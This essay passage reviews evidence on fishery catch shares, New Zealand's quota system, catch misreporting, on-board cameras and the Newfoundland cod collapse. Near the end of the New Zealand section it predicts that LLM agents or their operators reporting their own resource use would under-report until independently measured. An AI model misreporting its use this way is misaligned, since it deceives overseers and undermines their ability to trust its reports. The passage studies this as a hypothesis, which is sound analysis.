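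That projection assumes that ITQs would work as well everywhere as they did where governments had chosen them, mostly in a few places such as Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia. It also uses catch as a proxy for stock size. If managers cut a catch from 24 to 2 so that a stock can recover, the fishery counts as collapsed even while its stock is growing. Catches of schooling fish can also stay high as the stock declines. Costello and colleagues acknowledged that stock size would have been a better measure, but no worldwide database of stock sizes existed.

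The other difficulty is that countries did not adopt ITQs at random. Those with capable fisheries agencies may be more likely to adopt them and also better at protecting fish in other ways (selection). The condition of the stock can also affect the decision to adopt ITQs (reverse causation). Fishers in a healthy fishery have profits to share, so they may agree on quotas more easily, and the quotas may then seem to have caused the stock's good condition. But a government may also introduce quotas to rescue a failing fishery, which would make them look less effective than they are.

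Matching fisheries by species or ecosystem removes some of these differences, but it can't remove those that researchers haven't measured, such as one government's growing determination to enforce its fishing laws.

### A test using neighbouring countries

Isaksen and Richter (2018), in *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons*, tried harder to separate cause from coincidence. Their main sample covers 7,234 fisheries from 1961 to 2006, each defined as one species in all or part of one country's waters. They looked at non-tradable quotas, territorial rights and fishing cooperatives as well as ITQs, but only about 4% of the fisheries had any of these.

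Fisheries that adopted catch shares differed from other fisheries even before they did so. They were in richer countries with stronger legal systems, fewer of them involved species that migrate long distances, and their collapse rates were already improving relative to those of other fisheries. Isaksen and Richter therefore compared each fishery with itself over time and adjusted for factors including national income, population growth and the collapse rate of other species in the same waters. This made the two groups' earlier trends more similar, though not identical.

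With these adjustments, catch shares lowered the probability that a fishery was in collapse by 7 to 8 percentage points. This is a large effect, since about 17% of the observations in the sample were of collapsed fisheries. There was little difference for about a decade, but the gap reached 7 points after 15 years, 11 after 20 and 21 after 26. The last figure depends on the few fisheries that had catch shares by 1980.

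To address reverse causation, Isaksen and Richter used an instrument, a variable that makes a policy more likely but affects the outcome only through that policy. They counted the tradable quota systems that the five nearest countries had for other resources, such as water, forests and pollution, five years earlier. A neighbour's market in water rights is some indication of the region's preference for market solutions, but it shouldn't affect a country's cod stocks. Each such system raised the probability that a fishery had catch shares by roughly 1.4 percentage points.

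The table shows the estimated change in the probability of collapse, in percentage points, by the number of adjustments for national conditions.

| Adjustments | Comparison over time | With the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| None | −10.1 | −8.1 (could be chance) |
| Few | −8.7 | −14.8 |
| More | −7.7 | −12.9 |
| Most | −7.0 | +7.6 (could be chance) |

The instrument gives larger estimated benefits in the two middle rows, but the effect disappears in the last row. That row covers 95 countries instead of 153 because the others lacked some of the data, so the different sample may explain the change. The instrument gives more consistent results for new collapses, with reductions of 8 to 10 percentage points a year. But only about 3% of fisheries collapse in an average year, so a reduction of that size is hard to take literally. The comparison over time gives a more plausible estimate of 1.4 to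 1.5 points.

The instrument would also give misleading results if a whole region became better at managing its environment, because neighbours would then adopt quotas for water while fish stocks improved for other reasons. Isaksen and Richter checked for something similar within countries. They assigned imaginary catch shares to fisheries that had none, choosing only waters where another species really had received them, and repeated this 20 times. The imaginary catch shares did not appear to reduce collapse in any of the 20 trials, so general good management in those countries is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

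Their results still rest mainly on catches. When they used surveyed stock sizes, which were available for only about 2% of the observations, catch shares appeared to help, but the effect could have been due to chance. A larger test with simulated stock sizes agreed with the main result, but it provides little independent support because the simulation derived them from the same catch records.

### Where catch shares seem to work best

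Tradable quotas lowered the probability of collapse by 7 to 9 percentage points and non-tradable ones by 4 to 6, depending on the adjustments. In most versions of the analysis, the gap between the two was small enough to be due to chance. In Chile, the only country with both kinds, the reductions were 11 and 6.6 points, but these figures came from just 25 fisheries.

A possible reason is that a holder who can sell a quota profits immediately from anything that improves the fishery's future, including a lower catch limit this year. But Isaksen and Richter could not test this, and they note that a market might also weaken fishers' sense of responsibility, especially when they lease their quotas from absentee owners. The inshore fishers Schlager studied organised themselves without needing to sell their rights, so good management does not require tradable rights.

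Catch shares were also more effective where legal protection of ownership was very strong. A quota is worth little as a long-term asset if a government may cancel it or let others ignore it. Nearly all the catch-share fisheries were in countries with good legal protection, so the comparison is between good and very good protection. It doesn't show how catch shares would perform in a country with weak courts.

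Fast-growing species benefited more, and sooner, than slow-growing ones. The effect was also larger for valuable species and in countries that traded more. Fast-growing species are common in tropical waters, where legal institutions are often weaker, so few fisheries without catch shares have both fast-growing species and strong institutions. Isaksen and Richter predict effects of 5 to 10 points for most of the fisheries that lack catch shares, but they extrapolate well beyond the countries that have tried catch shares.

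### Steadier catches, similar stocks

Studies that use estimates of biomass, the total weight of fish in a stock, are less encouraging. In *Ecological indicators display reduced variation in North American catch share fisheries*, Essington (2010) examined 15 programmes and found that catch shares made landings and the fraction of the stock caught vary less from year to year, but had little effect on their averages or on the average size of the stock.

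*Can catch share fisheries better track management targets?* (Melnychuk, Essington and colleagues, 2012) widened the comparison to 345 stocks around the world. For 2000 to 2004, it compared each stock's catch with its limit, and the fraction caught and the biomass with their targets. Targets matter because a good policy won't always increase the number of fish. A lightly fished stock can support more fishing, so managers may reasonably let it shrink towards its most productive size, but an overfished stock should grow.

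Catches stayed closer to the limit under catch shares, but there was no sign that biomass did any better. The region a fishery was in mattered more than any other factor. The fraction of stocks that were over-exploited, meaning that boats took too large a part of the stock each year, varied with the type of control:

| Main control on fishing | Stocks over-exploited |
|---|---|
| Limits on effort, such as days at sea, or on fish size | 41% |
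| One catch limit for the whole fleet | 13% |
| Catch shares | 9% |

The large difference is between fisheries with a catch limit and those without one, and dividing the limit into shares is associated with a further drop of only four points. Selection could also affect these figures, but they distinguish dividing a limit into shares from having a limit. Isaksen and Richter compared catch-share fisheries with all others, and they report that most of the world's stocks are still under open access, so much of the benefit they found could come simply from having a limit.

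Catch shares appear to prevent collapse without increasing biomass, which is still odd. The explanation may be partly statistical, since a catch that varies less from year to year is less likely to dip below 10% of its record high, even if the average stock is no larger. Isaksen and Richter also cite later work by Costello and Corbett Grainger, who found that ITQs helped overexploited stocks but had no effect on healthy ones. An average over both kinds would hide that benefit. Biomass estimates also come mostly from rich countries that can afford surveys, where stocks have less room to improve, and five years of data may miss an effect that takes a decade to appear.

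*Catch shares, fisheries, and ecological stewardship* (Essington, Melnychuk and colleagues, 2012) likewise found no direct link between the adoption of catch shares and how a fishery then developed. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2014) reviewed this group of studies and concluded that catch shares help but do not make up for catch limits that exceed scientific advice. The biomass studies make it hard to credit catch shares alone with halving the rate of collapse, though they don't show that catch shares are useless for conservation.

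### Enforced limits without shares

If the catch limit accounts for most of the benefit of catch shares, fisheries that enforce a sound limit should do well even without them. Melnychuk, Banobi and Hilborn (2013), in *Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives*, studied groundfish off Alaska, British Columbia and the US West Coast. Nearly all the stocks in British Columbia had individual quotas, while most stocks in the two American regions did not.

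Boats in all three regions fished cautiously, catching 57% of the limit on average, and biomass was a third above its target. Individual quotas had little overall effect on the condition of the stocks. No Alaskan groundfish stock had been overfished since foreign fleets left in the late 1970s, although boats there still raced for many species. Racing can evidently waste a lot of money without depleting the stocks, if managers close the season in time.

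Melnychuk and colleagues warn that their method probably understates the value of quotas in British Columbia, where few stocks lacked them and could serve as a comparison. The province also had fewer stock assessments and looser enforcement than the American regions, so quotas may have mattered more there. Fisheries in all three regions are well managed by world standards. A fleet-wide limit might fail where nobody can count the catch quickly enough to close the season.

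More recent evidence comes from rebuilding rules that the US Congress introduced in 1996. When a stock falls below a set threshold, often half the size that gives the largest sustainable catch, managers must restrict fishing so that it recovers within ten years, if its biology allows. In the worked example, the threshold would be a stock of 25.

Frank and Oremus (2025), in *Regulating Biological Resources*, compared American stocks that fell below the threshold between 1990 and 2016 with European stocks that did the same. The European Union had no similar requirement until 2013. Judging by the European stocks, American stocks in rebuilding plans were 52% larger six to ten years after the fall than they would have been without the plans. Catches had returned to roughly their earlier levels, though these estimates are imprecise.

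As a second check, Frank and Oremus looked at how depleted American stocks had fared before the law. Stocks that fell below the threshold before 1989 kept shrinking over the following decade, while those that fell below it after 1995 grew. Fishers eventually gained as well. For at least 69% of the stocks that fully recovered, total revenue was higher than it would probably have been without a plan, even after counting the lean years and discounting later income. That figure leaves out stocks that never recovered, so it overstates how often a rebuilding plan raises revenue.

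American managers enforce these restrictions mainly through permits, closed areas, gear rules and limits on days at sea, and less often through individual quotas. The law therefore shows that governments can rebuild stocks without relying mainly on catch shares, although some of the American stocks had them. Binding annual catch limits became general only in 2010, so the study tests the duty to rebuild a stock more than it tests any single kind of limit.

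Enforcement made a clear difference. Stocks recovered more strongly where catches stayed within the limit and where managers had left a larger margin for error. In New England, boats often exceeded their limits. Frank and Oremus found that outside New England, the fraction of the stock that American boats caught fell by about 12% relative to Europe. With New England included, they found no clear fall.

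A catch limit can fail even when every holder has a secure share of it. Managers may set the limit too high because they overestimate the stock, as they did with Newfoundland cod, or holders may hide part of their catch, as some did in New Zealand's quota market.

### A prediction about LLM agents

Catch shares slow the race to fish by guaranteeing each holder a portion of the catch, and guaranteed shares should also slow a race between LLM agents that draw on a fixed pool of credits or a limited harvest. Any effect on the resource itself is harder to reproduce with agents, because it depends on holders who expect to profit from a healthier stock years later and who can press for a lower limit. Those holders would be the agents' operators, since an agent that only carries out today's task has no interest in the resource's future.

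Secure individual shares should lead LLM agents to spread their use of a resource over the period instead of rushing to use it first, but should protect the resource only if the total limit is low enough and enforced. If the shares add up to more than the resource can replace, agents should deplete it about as often as they would under the same limit without shares. These predictions are wrong if agents with secure shares still rush, or if dividing an excessive limit into shares is enough to save the resource.

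## Quota trading and false reporting in New Zealand

A catch share works only if somebody counts what each holder catches. New Zealand has run one of the world's largest catch-share systems since 1986, and for most of that time fishers counted much of the catch themselves. Quota trading made fishing more profitable, but the system also gave crews a reason to throw fish overboard and leave them unreported.

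### How the system works

The Quota Management System divides New Zealand's fish into more than 600 stocks, most of them one species in one area. The fisheries minister sets a total catch limit for each stock and sets aside part of it for recreational fishing, Māori customary fishing and deaths not counted in landings, such as those of discarded fish. The rest is the commercial limit.

Quota is a permanent share of that commercial limit. In 1986, the government gave fishers quota as fixed tonnages, based largely on their past catches. To lower a limit, it had to buy quota back, which was expensive. In 1990, it converted the tonnages into percentages, so a cut in the limit now reduces every holder's catch in proportion.

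Each year, quota gives its owner an annual catch entitlement, the right to catch a set number of kilograms of fish in that year only. An owner can sell the quota itself, or keep it and sell the year's entitlement. Many skippers own no quota and buy entitlement every year.

A crew must report its catch and then cover it with entitlement, which it can still buy after landing the fish. The government charges a "deemed value" for each uncovered kilogram, and for many stocks the rate rises with the size of the excess. This leeway exists because nets and hooks also catch species the crew wasn't targeting. In the Science Media Centre's *NZ Fisheries catch under-reported*, a collection of scientists' comments, the fisheries scientist Matthew Dunn says such accidental catches are very hard to avoid inshore, where many species live on the same grounds.

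### When dumping pays

Suppose a skipper has no entitlement left and hauls in one more kilogram of fish. The skipper has already paid to catch it. Per kilogram, good fish sells for $4, entitlement costs $2 and the deemed value is $3. The table shows what the skipper gains or loses from each choice.

| The extra kilogram | Buy entitlement and land it | Land it and pay the deemed value | Dump it unseen |
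|---|---|---|---|
| Good fish, worth $4 | +$2.00 | +$1.00 | $0 |
| Damaged fish, worth $1.50 | −$0.50 | −$1.50 | $0 |
| Good fish, but nobody will sell entitlement and the deemed value is $5 | Not possible | −$1.00 | $0 |

The skipper lands the good fish and leases entitlement to cover it, but is better off dumping the damaged one. Even a skipper with spare entitlement gains 50 cents by dumping the damaged fish, because landing it earns $1.50 but uses up entitlement that another boat would have leased for $2. Throwing back poorer fish to save entitlement for better ones is called high-grading.

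The minister therefore has little room in setting the deemed value. Below $2, crews would pay the charge instead of buying entitlement, and the fleet would exceed its limit. Above $4, a crew would lose money on every fish it landed without entitlement. No charge works for the damaged fish, because any charge high enough to protect the limit is more than the fish is worth.

The law generally forbids crews to dump quota fish, so a skipper also has to consider the risk of being caught. If the penalty were $100 a kilogram, a 0.5% chance of detection would cancel the 50-cent gain from dumping. But on a boat far from shore with no outsider on board, the chance may be close to zero, and even a very large fine would do little to deter dumping.

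### What trading achieved

Trade tends to move entitlement to the boats that can fish most cheaply. Suppose fish sells for $5 a kilogram, and one boat can catch a kilogram for $1 while another needs $3. With entitlement for one kilogram, the first boat's owner makes $4 and the second's makes $2. If the second owner sells the entitlement to the first for $3, both are $1 better off, and the fleet catches the same amount of fish at a lower cost.

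*Fishing Quota Markets* (Newell, Sanchirico and Kerr, 2005) analyzed 15 years of New Zealand quota prices, covering more than 30 species. The economically important fisheries had enough trade to support a reasonably competitive market, and the prices buyers paid for the same kind of quota moved closer together over the years. After adjusting for other influences on prices, the paper found that quota had become more valuable, which is consistent with more profitable fishing.

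Quota prices are informative because the right to fish is worth something only if fishing makes money. In the earlier example with a limit of 24, 40 boats make a combined profit of 16, so the right to catch one unit is worth up to 0.67 a year. When 120 boats race for the same 24 units, they make no profit, and nobody would pay for the right to join them. But quota prices mainly measure the owners' expected profits, so they would also rise if crews accepted lower wages, and we can learn little from them about how many fish crews throw overboard.

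### Who owns the quota

The trades that cut costs also concentrated ownership. Yandle and Dewees (2008), in *Consolidation in an Individual Transferable Quota Regime*, followed New Zealand's quota holdings from 1986 to 1999 and found that they became more concentrated as smaller owners left. The law caps each owner's share of the quota at 35% for most species, so three companies could still hold all the quota for one of those species.

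Government decisions, as well as trading, determined who held quota. In 1992, the government settled Māori claims to the fisheries partly by giving Māori a half share of Sealord, a large fishing company, and 20% of the quota for species later added to the system.

Iceland made nearly all its quotas tradable in 1990, and a similar consolidation there caused a longer and more bitter dispute. Many Icelanders objected that the first holders had received a national resource for free and could then sell or lease it. In 2007 the United Nations Human Rights Committee sided with two Icelandic fishermen, finding that the system discriminated against people who had to obtain quota from the first holders.

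Leasing also separates the quota owner from the skipper. The owner profits in later years if the stock stays healthy, but the skipper decides which fish to throw overboard. An LLM agent's operator is separated from the agent in a similar way.

### Comparing boats with and without observers

Fisheries observers, who sail on some trips to record the catch, used to be the main independent check at sea. In small-boat inshore fisheries, they often covered less than 5% of a year's fishing, according to *Increased fisher-reporting of seabird captures during an electronic-monitoring trial* (Tremblay-Boyer and Abraham, 2020). Records of the other trips depended largely on what the skipper wrote down.

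Bremner, Johnstone and colleagues (2009), in *Unreported bycatch in the New Zealand West Coast South Island hoki fishery*, used records from trawlers with government observers to predict what the other trawlers would have caught, then compared the predictions with what those trawlers reported. Hoki is a deep-water fish, and bycatch is whatever else comes up in the net. The difference between predicted and reported catches was statistically significant, which they concluded was clear evidence of misreporting.

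The comparison assumes that boats fish much the same way with and without an observer. If crews avoid bycatch when observed, the prediction for the other boats will be too low, and the study will understate how much they hid. The study could overstate the problem if observers tended to sail on boats that caught more bycatch for other reasons. It also cannot show that tradable quotas caused the misreporting, because it did not compare the fishery with one under different rules.

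### The 2016 catch reconstruction

Simmons and colleagues (2016) produced a much larger and more disputed estimate in *Reconstruction of marine fisheries catches for New Zealand (1950-2010)*. They started with official catch figures and added estimates of unreported landings, discarded fish, and recreational and customary catches. They based these additions on stock assessments, published and unpublished studies, government documents and more than 300 interviews.

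The total for 1950 to 2010 was 2.7 times the catch New Zealand reported to the FAO. For the years since the quota system began in 1986, it was 2.1 times the reported catch. Unreported commercial catch and discards made up most of the difference. Glenn Simmons, the lead author, said in Gulf Journal's *Catch reconstruction* (2016) that he was struck by how much misreporting took place at sea and on land to avoid deemed values.

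Shelton Harley, who managed fisheries science at New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries, called the comparison misleading because the FAO asks countries only for landed catch, which excludes discards. He also said that the ministry allows for discards when it sets limits, and that the number of fish left in the sea is a better measure of sustainability than the number taken out.

Given Harley's point about the FAO, a ratio of 2.1 doesn't mean that fishers hid more than half their catch. If a fleet lands and honestly reports 100 tonnes, legally discards another 20, and recreational fishers take 10, the reconstructed catch is 1.3 times the reported catch, though nobody has lied. But Harley's objection can't explain the commercial landings that the researchers believe went unreported, which should have been in the figures.

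A second criticism came from NIWA, a government research institute. Its scientists had estimated from observer records, which covered about 20–25% of the fishing, that discards in offshore fisheries were 6.6% of the catch for 1991 to 2013. Simmons and colleagues had estimated the rate at 20–50% or more.

The Science Media Centre's *Fish report authors respond to criticisms* reproduces part of the researchers' reply. They said that NIWA's 6.6% figure came from only six of the 628 fisheries in the quota system, and only from boats that carried observers, where they argued skippers behave differently because they are being watched. They also said that more than half of the commercial catch had gone unreported. NIWA's Owen Anderson agreed that the institute's estimate did not try to include discarding that crews hid from observers. Because the dispute is about this hidden discarding, 6.6% is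 a poor guide to what happened on boats without observers.

The reconstruction also has weaknesses. Dunn warned that interviews with fishers are uncertain and often biased, and that ministry investigations tend to target fisheries where officials already suspect a problem. He accepted that crews dumped fish and reported less than they caught. But he thought the worst under-reporting in some deep-sea fisheries dated from the 1980s, when the true catch may have been up to double the reported one, and that most of it had ended by the mid-1990s. The evidence for widespread misreporting is strong, but the figure of 2.1 is a rough estimate that also includes catches nobody had to report.

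The researchers' figures also suggest that the quota system did not cause the whole problem. If the true catch was 2.7 times the reported catch over the full period and 2.1 times after 1986, the ratio before 1986 must have been higher than 2.7. Simmons and colleagues did not regard the quota system as the cause, but said it left some problems unsolved and created new ones. The industry was already misreporting its catch, and deemed values and high-grading gave crews new reasons to do so.

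### Why missing catch matters

Steve Dawson, a marine scientist at the University of Otago, noted that most New Zealand fisheries had limits based only on reported catch and fishing effort. False reports can therefore distort the limits themselves, though not always in the direction one would expect.

Dunn pointed out an irony in the reconstruction, which is that larger past catches could mean there are more fish in the sea than scientists think. Suppose boats report a catch of 10 tonnes, and scientists see that the stock has shrunk by a tenth. Ignoring growth, they conclude that the stock held 100 tonnes before the catch. If the boats really caught 20 tonnes, it held 200.

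A constant rate of under-reporting can even cancel itself out. If managers estimate the stock at 100 tonnes and allow a catch of 10%, the limit is 10 tonnes. Crews that report half their catch will take 20 tonnes, which is still 10% if the real stock is 200 tonnes. But if they start to report only a third, they will take 30 tonnes under the same limit, and the reports will look no different. A manager who relies on self-reported figures needs to know whether the error is changing, which the reports alone can't show.

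### Cameras and reported catch

New Zealand's government agreed in 2016 to put cameras on fishing boats after an official inquiry led by Michael Heron reported evidence of illegal discarding (Fisheries New Zealand, 2021). The main rollout did not begin until August 2023.

The clearest evidence of how cameras affect reporting comes from an earlier trial. From October 2016, some longline boats fishing for snapper and bluenose off the north-east coast volunteered to carry cameras. Tremblay-Boyer and Abraham found that skippers of the trial boats in the snapper fishery reported about one accidental seabird capture for every 227,000 hooks before the trial and about one for every 112,000 during it.

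Some of that rise might have come from changes in season or in which boats were fishing, so the researchers used a statistical model that adjusted for both and, in some versions, for location. Among the volunteer boats, reported captures were 1.6 times as high with a camera as without one. When the model included the rest of the snapper fleet, the estimate was 2.2 times. Volunteers may differ from other skippers, and they may have reported more carefully because they knew they were in a trial. Still, the result is better evidence than a comparison of dates.

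*Overview of the rollout of on-board cameras on commercial fishing vessels* (Bolger, 2024), a briefing to the fisheries minister, describes a national system that works by spot checks. Two to four cameras record each boat's fishing and send the footage ashore over the mobile network. Software matches the footage with the skipper's electronic report, and staff review a sample for discrepancies. By February 2024 they had reviewed about 2,100 of nearly 6,500 fishing events (such as the haul of one net) and referred 41 to enforcement officers.

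Reports from boats with cameras changed quickly. The table compares them with reports from 2018 until the cameras started operating. The February 2024 figures come from Bolger, and the April figures come from RNZ and Newsroom.

| What fishers reported | February 2024 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of discarded fish | Up 30% | Up 46% |
| Number of fish species in the catch | Up 25% | Up 34% |
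| Dolphin captures | 2.5 times | 6.8 times |
| Albatross captures and other contacts | 3.7 times | 3.5 times |

RNZ's *Fishers more 'vigilant' with reporting after on-boat cameras introduced* (2024) reports that the April figures cover 127 boats. Newsroom stresses that the figures are the fishers' own reports, not counts from the footage. They measure a change in reporting and don't show that crews caught more dolphins or discarded more fish than before. Jeremy Helson, chief executive of the industry body Seafood New Zealand, thought reporting had changed mainly because crews had become more vigilant, but noted that the data covered only part of a year and that seasons could also matter.

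The dolphin figure is an imprecise measure of past under-reporting. Captures are rare, so a few extra reports can change the ratio a lot, and it nearly tripled between February and April. But the rise was more than a brief reaction to new equipment. In the Otago Daily Times' *Dolphin reports soar as cameras increase*, officials put reported dolphin captures at 6.1 times the earlier level as of April 2025 and called the change in reporting sustained.

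Reported discards of some popular species rose far more than the total. According to Bolger, trawl crews reported 9.5 times as many discarded kingfish and 12.8 times as many undersized snapper. Seafood New Zealand's *The value add of cameras* objects that percentage increases can sound dramatic when the numbers behind them are small, and says the footage shows most fishers doing the right thing. That is compatible with the earlier evidence, since crews may report accurately now because they have cameras on board.

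Bolger expected only about 255 of roughly 800 commercial boats to carry cameras, but those 255 took about 85% of the inshore finfish catch. Sealord's deep-water boats had no cameras in 2024. Bolger put the running cost at NZ$15.3 million a year, or about NZ$60,000 for each boat with cameras. Companies and the government have argued over who should pay. In 2025, the government proposed that from October 2026 quota owners pay for the equipment, the footage review and some enforcement (Fisheries New Zealand, *Cost recovery proposals for on-board cameras*, 2025).

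### The fight over the footage

Under New Zealand's Official Information Act, anyone can ask for information the government holds, including camera footage, although officials may withhold it for reasons such as privacy. In August 2025, Fisheries New Zealand (2025) proposed to exempt the footage from the Act altogether. Many crew members live on their boats for months at a time, and Bolger had warned that even footage of lawful fishing could damage a company's reputation.

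The government put the exemption into its 2026 Fisheries Amendment Bill. The New Zealand Government (2026) said officials could still share footage for enforcement and research, and the public could still request written summaries. Environmental groups opposed the change. A skipper's incentive to report honestly depends mainly on whether officials can see the deck, and the Bill would not have stopped them from seeing it. Public access is a check on the officials, which matters in New Zealand because, according to Simmons and colleagues, internal reports showed that the ministry had known about large-scale dumping for over a decade and had sometimes not prosecuted.

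*Why fisheries policy is such a hot issue this election* (MacManus, 2026) explains that the Bill would also have reduced penalties for boats that exceed their quota. In the example of the extra kilogram, a lower charge makes dumping less attractive, but if the charge falls below the price of entitlement, crews have less reason to stay within the limit.

Recreational fishers turned against the Bill, largely because they feared for fish stocks, and two of the three governing parties, National and Act, withdrew their support. In June 2026 the fisheries minister, Shane Jones, paused the Bill. Greenpeace's *Jones fails to force through Fisheries Amendment Bill before election* (2026) welcomed the delay but warned that the Bill could still go ahead. Jones's party, New Zealand First, had not abandoned it by October.

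The matter remained unresolved after the election. Final results on 27 November left the governing coalition one seat short of a majority and dependent on the centrist Opportunity Party (The Jerusalem Post, *New Zealand election final results leave Luxon's coalition one seat short*). Opportunity wants to phase out bottom trawling, in which boats drag heavy nets over the sea floor, while New Zealand First has been close to the fishing industry. The parties were still negotiating on 1 December (Chapman, 2026, *Untangling the spider's web of coalition negotiations*). The Bill can't go forward unless the new Parliament revives it, and the footage remains subject to information requests until the law changes.

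A smaller change took effect on 18 December 2025. Cameras must now record during fishing, related work such as sorting, and travel to and from fishing grounds, but not while a boat is at anchor or drifting, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries (2025).

### A prediction about self-reported use

New Zealand's fishing crews wrote their own reports. A full report could cost them money, and nobody could check the reports from most trips. The same conditions could arise when LLM agents share a resource and an authority relies on them or their operators to declare how much they used.

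If agents or their operators report their own use and are charged for overuse, they will probably under-report until someone measures use independently. Reported use will then probably rise, even if actual use does not. Spot checks may produce most of the rise, since New Zealand's reviewers watched less than a third of the footage.

The prediction is wrong if self-reports already match independent measurements, or if they are too high about as often as they are too low, which would suggest poor record-keeping. Operators who pay the charge have the same motive as a skipper, though their agents may not. The prediction doesn't apply where the owner of a resource meters every use, as providers of computing power commonly do.

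## Misjudged stocks and revealing closures: Newfoundland cod and Peruvian anchoveta

Managers can set a harmful rule even when fishers report their catches honestly. Off Newfoundland, scientists believed cod were plentiful while the stock was collapsing, partly because accurate records showed good catches. Off Peru, officials closed waters where boats were catching young fish, and the announcements showed other boats where to go.

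### How managers set the cod limit

Northern cod live off Labrador and north-eastern Newfoundland and once supported the largest cod fishery in the world. Canada took control of most of the fishing grounds in 1977 and aimed to catch only about a fifth of the fishable stock each year. Any error in the estimate of the stock carried over into the catch limit, so even this seemingly cautious target could allow heavy fishing. If scientists believe there are 1,000 tonnes of cod when there are only 500, a limit of 200 tonnes takes 40% of the fish.

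Nobody can count cod directly, so scientists worked backwards from the catch. Suppose boats catch 30 cod from a group hatched in the same year, then 20 more from that group the next year and the last 10 the year after. If none died naturally, 60 were alive before the first catch. But if boats have caught only the first 30, scientists can't tell from the catch whether another 30 or another 90 remain. Estimates for a given year improve as later catches come in, so the least reliable estimate is for the current year, which is the one that matters for the next catch limit.

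The scientists used two other measures to estimate how many fish were still alive. One came from research surveys, in which a government vessel towed a net through a sample of locations. The other was the commercial catch rate, the amount of fish boats caught for a given amount of fishing.

### Why catch rates stayed high

The Gordon–Schaefer model assumes that a boat's catch is proportional to the stock, so losing half the fish halves the catch rate. This would be true if cod were evenly spread and skippers chose their fishing spots at random, but cod gather in dense groups and skippers look for them.

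In *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*, Hutchings (1996) used the research surveys to show how the stock had thinned out. The table gives the proportion of survey tows that caught each amount of cod.

| Cod caught in one tow | 1981 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 100 kg | 76% | 97% |
| 100 to 500 kg | 22% | 2% |
| More than 500 kg | About 1.5% | About 1.5% |

The moderately dense areas had almost disappeared, but the densest groups were as common as before and vanished only after 1992. Hutchings explained this with a model in which a small, constant number of dense groups draw in fish from the thinner areas around them. Crews that fish the dense groups notice little change until the surrounding areas are almost empty.

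Suppose the dense groups always hold a total of 200 tonnes of cod, and boats fish only there. Managers who rely on catch rates alone would keep estimating the stock at 1,000 tonnes and setting a catch limit of 200 tonnes.

| True stock | Cod in dense groups | Estimated stock | Limit | Part of the true stock taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| 600 | 200 | 1,000 | 200 | 33% |
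| 400 | 200 | 1,000 | 200 | 50% |

The same limit becomes more destructive as the stock shrinks. Canadian scientists made a smaller error than this because they also had the surveys. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* re-examines how catch rates entered the estimates, and cautions that people had not always checked the lessons they drew from the cod collapse against the data. Catch rates may therefore account for only part of the overestimate.

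### From overestimate to closure

In 1988, the catch limit was 266,000 tonnes. Early the next year, the government's scientists concluded that catching a fifth of the stock would mean a limit of only about 125,000 tonnes. They now thought the stock was less than half the size that the 1988 limit implied.

The government set the 1989 limit at 235,000 tonnes. If 125,000 tonnes was a fifth of the stock, 235,000 was nearly two-fifths. *Unnatural Disaster* (2000), a critique by the Canadian campaign group Probe International, blames politicians who wanted to keep voters in work, subsidised the industry's expansion and set limits above the scientific advice. Earlier forecasts of a growing stock had also encouraged the industry to expand, which made a deep cut more painful. Poor estimates therefore explain the excessive limits before 1989 better than those from 1989 onwards, which the government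 set after it knew about the error.

In July 1992, the government closed the cod fishery, at first for two years, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs. The stock remained very small for more than a decade, then grew slowly. The government allowed limited fishing during this period, so the cod were never completely protected.

Canada officially ended the closure in June 2024 with a limit of 18,000 tonnes, and raised the limit to 38,000 for 2025. The reopening was easier to justify because in 2023 scientists had adopted a model that used data back to 1954 and had lowered the threshold for considering the stock critically depleted. By the new standard, the cod had been out of the critical range for several years. The reopening calls for some caution because it depends partly on a revised model, given how the fishery collapsed.

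### Fishing or the environment

Many scientists thought changes in the ocean had contributed to the collapse. Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000) pointed to colder water and a decline in capelin, small fish that cod eat, in the northern part of the cod's range. On this account, the cod crowded into the south, where boats caught them easily even as their numbers fell. But Hutchings found no southward shift to match the loss of fish, and concluded that overfishing was the only significant cause.

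Government biologists' analysis suggested that more cod were dying of natural causes, which gave them another reason to suspect the environment. Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, noted that this analysis assumed a survey's errors for fish of different ages were independent. That is doubtful, because a survey vessel that happens to tow through several dense groups will overestimate cod of many ages at once. A normal survey the following year would then look like evidence of a mass die-off.

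In *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman tested another possible cause of the collapse, a shortage of young fish. They found no shortage in six Canadian cod stocks that had collapsed by 1993, and calculated that they would almost certainly have detected a 20% fall in the number of young fish.

Supporters of the environmental explanation also note that separate cod stocks declined together between about 1985 and the early 1990s, as they might if ocean conditions had changed for all of them. But the same government managed many of these stocks, so the timing doesn't rule out overfishing. The evidence is stronger for heavy fishing as the main cause, although cold water and scarce food may have worsened the collapse and delayed the recovery. Catch rates would have been misleading under either explanation, because boats could still find dense groups of cod.

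### Overestimates in other stocks

Scientists have overestimated other depleted stocks besides cod. Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, compared older estimates with later ones for 230 stocks worldwide. For example, they would compare a 2010 estimate of that year's fish numbers with the most recent assessment's estimate for 2010. The later estimate should usually be more accurate because it uses more years of catch data.

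They measured each stock as a fraction of its largest estimated size. On average, the older assessments put this fraction 11.5% too high, and about one in six of the older estimates were more than 1.5 times the later ones. The errors depended on the stock's condition. With 14 years of hindsight, estimates for collapsed stocks fell by half, while those for the healthiest stocks rose by 23%. A stock counted as collapsed if it had fallen below a tenth of its largest size, whereas Costello and colleagues used a tenth of the largest catch.

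An article from GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes how scientists revised their estimate of jackass morwong, a fish caught off south-eastern Australia. In 2009, they put the stock at 4,680 tonnes, or 22% of its original size. In 2014, they lowered the 2009 figure to 3,330 tonnes, or 12%. The percentage fell partly because they now thought the original stock had been larger. Managers often restrict fishing when a stock falls below 20%, so the first estimate was just high enough to suggest that the stock was safe.

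Overestimating only the latest year can also create what Edgar and colleagues call a phantom recovery. Suppose a stock has stayed at 20 tonnes for three years, but scientists estimate 20, 21 and 26 and conclude that it is growing. A few years later, with more data, they lower the last estimate and the growth disappears, but the new assessment may show another false recovery in its final year.

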